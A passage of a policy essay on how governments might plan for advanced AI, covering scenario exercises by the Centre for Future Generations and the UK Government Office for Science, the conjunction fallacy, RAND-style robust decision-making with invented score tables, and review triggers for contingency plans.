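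The team also dropped futures in which powerful AI models are free to download and no large-scale misuse follows. It did so "not because it is unlikely" but because misuse matters more to policymakers. The fact that freely available models always lead to misuse in these scenarios therefore reflects the team's priorities and isn't evidence of how likely misuse is. The team considered giving each scenario a likelihood but decided against it.

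Outside criticism improved the result. The first draft assumed an arms race would end in acute conflict, but some of the experts thought a long, wary stand-off was also plausible, so the team wrote both endings.

The British government's scientific advisers used a similar method. For their first set of scenarios, made in 2023 with more than 70 experts, they chose five uncertainties and described two extremes for each, which gave 32 combinations. They checked each outcome against the others, which reduced the combinations to 13, and the experts voted for the five they found most varied and informative. The Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) updates that set. It treats job losses and the use of AI as separate uncertainties, making six in total, and scores each scenario from 1 to 5 on each. The report describes five of the 15,625 possible combinations of scores. The office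 added one of these scenarios, "Augmented Growth", to give a more balanced picture of risks and opportunities.

Scenarios like these are useful for combining facts that people usually consider separately. In "Transformation Economy", AI displaces a large proportion of Britain's office workers by 2030 while most of the profits go abroad. A finance minister who reads it has to think about losing income tax while having no domestic AI companies to tax instead. That situation is much closer to Hammond's poor and overstretched state than to the rich one that Kulveit and colleagues describe. Most people thinking only about unemployment or only about trade might miss it.

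But neither exercise varies how institutions themselves might change, which is what a forecaster of institutions most wants to know. None of the Centre for Future Generations' nine questions concerns whether legislatures, courts or elections keep their power. The team excluded public backlash because it saw it as a cause of other developments, and job losses because it saw them as a consequence. The Government Office for Science deliberately left out all responses by the British government so that departments could test their own policies against the scenarios. That is sensible for its readers, but it means the scenarios hold government policy fixed while everything around it changes. The office accepts that public trust could be one of the most important factors, especially if it led governments to intervene, but treats such interventions as out of scope.

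### What a detail costs

Each added detail makes a scenario easier to picture but less likely to come true. The probabilities below are invented, and each assumes that the earlier details have happened.

| Detail added to the story of 2065 | Chance, given the details above it | Chance of the whole story |
|---|---|---|
| AI does most paid work | 50% | 50% |
| AI companies pay most of the tax | 60% | 30% |
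| Machines do most of the policing | 50% | 15% |
| Parliament meets, but passes whatever AI systems draft | 60% | 9% |

Each step is at least as likely as not, but the whole story has a 9 per cent chance. Many readers would still find the four-part story more convincing than its last line alone, because the first three lines explain how parliament lost its power. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman found this effect even among professionals at a forecasting conference in 1982. They asked one group to estimate the chance of a break in relations between the United States and the Soviet Union, and another to estimate the chance of a Soviet invasion of Poland followed by such a break. The second group gave the higher figure, although such a break could also happen without an invasion.

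Even a carefully written scenario is unlikely to be right in every detail. If it has ten details, each 90 per cent likely given the ones before, the chance that all ten are right is only 35 per cent. The Centre for Future Generations wrote its scenarios year by year, so they contain many more than ten details. A vaguer scenario is more likely to come true but gives officials less to plan with. The Government Office for Science deals with this problem by saying that the real future will mix elements of all five of its scenarios. This is surely right, but it also means that no outcome could show the set to be wrong.

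### Choosing a policy without a forecast

If nobody can supply trustworthy probabilities, a government might look for a policy that doesn't need them. In *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years*, Lempert, Popper and Bankes (2003) present a method for this, developed at RAND for "deep uncertainty", where people do not know or cannot agree on how the world works, how probable the outcomes are, or which outcomes would be good. Analysts using the method look for a robust policy, one that does reasonably well compared with the alternatives across a wide range of futures. Analysts usually look for the policy that does best in the future they consider most likely.

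Suppose a parliament wants to keep its power as machine police become possible. It could ban them, or allow them in stages, with inspectors from parliament, the courts and the opposition who must approve each expansion. The scores are invented ratings, out of 10, of how much power parliament has left in 2065.

| Future | Ban | Staged approval |
|---|---|---|
| Machine police stay expensive | 9 | 8 |
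| They become cheap, and the government obeys the law | 9 | 7 |
| They become cheap, and an emergency sweeps the law aside | 1 | 6 |
| **Largest shortfall against the better policy** | **5** | **2** |

The ban does worst in the emergency because the government then buys machines in a hurry and nobody has ever inspected one. If the other two futures are equally likely, the ban has a higher average score than staged approval as long as the chance of the emergency is below 23 per cent. A parliament that does not know whether that chance is 10 per cent or 50 cannot find the best policy by averaging. It can still see that staged approval never scores more than 2 points below the better policy in any future, while the ban may score 5 points below.

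Lempert and colleagues use a computer to do this across hundreds to millions of futures. In their example, they looked for a way to combine economic growth with environmental protection over the twenty-first century. They tried fixed policies first, but each failed badly in some futures. The policy that held up set environmental targets for the next ten years, adjusted its measures every year to meet them, and eased off if the cost rose too high. *Shaping the Future* (Popper, Lempert and Bankes, 2005) calls the last part a "safety valve". Robust policies are often adaptive, because getting a rule right at the start matters less if it can be changed later.

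Somebody still has to choose which futures to include, and that choice is subject to the same ignorance that made forecasting hopeless. A fourth row in the table could describe a future in which the machines contain a hidden flaw that the inspectors miss, and a general uses it to take command of all of them. The ban might score 8 in that future and staged approval 1. The largest shortfall of staged approval would then be 7, and the ban would become the robust choice, even though nothing had changed except that somebody had thought of another future.

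Generating a million futures is of limited help because a computer can vary only what its programmers put into the model. Lempert and colleagues could start from an existing model of population, output and pollution. There is no comparable model of parliaments, and a million runs of a bad one would all share its mistakes. Counting the futures in which a policy works can also introduce probabilities that nobody has stated. If the analysts include ten versions of the emergency scenario and one of the hidden flaw scenario, a policy that survives emergencies will seem to work in nearly all of them.

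Lempert and colleagues tried to address this problem by asking others at RAND to invent surprises that broke with current trends, then testing their policy against them. They also used a computer to search for futures in which the policy fails, and described choosing the policy as a bet that those futures would not happen. Treating the choice as a bet is the most useful part of their method. In the example, if the small differences in the first two rows are ignored, staged approval is the better bet as long as the emergency is more than 1.4 times as likely as the hidden flaw, because 7 ÷ 5 is 1.4. Members of parliament may be unable to put a number on either danger and still have a view about which is greater. They need some knowledge to judge this, though less than a forecast requires, and the method gives no protection against a future that nobody imagined.

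### Triggers and contingency plans

Sarma and colleagues recommend that governments write contingency plans for early AGI and agree beforehand on what evidence would make them reconsider their policies. They suggest two triggers: AI that can finish software projects lasting several weeks by itself, and AI that does more than half of AI research. They also recommend different evidence for different policies. A model that can help to design a pathogen is dangerous as soon as it exists, so security rules should respond to what AI can do. Governments can wait until effects appear in wages and employment before helping displaced workers, provided they have already built the system to deliver that help, which takes years of legislation.

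They advise against tripwires that set off a response automatically. AI has already passed professional examinations and mastered tests designed to last for years, but none of these milestones changed policy dramatically on its own. Thresholds are hard to choose in advance, people dispute what they mean once AI crosses them, and the right response depends on circumstances that nobody foresaw. A trigger should therefore start a review, with the decision left open.

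Triggers can also occur before the plans are ready. The Government Office for Science cites METR estimates that the software tasks AI could complete about half the time grew from roughly 4 minutes of human work in March 2024 to 12 hours in February 2026, doubling about every three months. At that pace, AI would reach two-week projects, or 80 working hours, around October 2026, some eight months later. Few legislatures could write, debate and pass a contingency plan in that time. Sarma and colleagues concede that on the shortest credible timelines many of the preparations they describe would come too late. They also warn that hasty rules can entrench the largest companies and discourage research without anyone noticing the loss.

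Slower triggers suit parliaments better, and the economists' forecasts are useful for these even if they are not very accurate. Suppose a law requires parliament to review the whole tax system once workers' share of economic output falls below 50 per cent. On the economists' overall forecast, the United States would reach that point in about 2050. If AI advances rapidly, a straight line between their figures for 2030 (52 per cent) and 2050 (45 per cent) reaches 50 per cent in about 2036. Legislators could see that they should draft the law before 2036 without knowing which date is right.

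A trigger of this kind still relies on the institution it is meant to protect. Someone independent has to publish the figure, and parliament has to act on it while it still has enough power to change the tax system. If AI companies already supply most of the government's revenue by then, the review may take place on time and change nothing. That is a reason to choose triggers that come early, even if they cause some false alarms.
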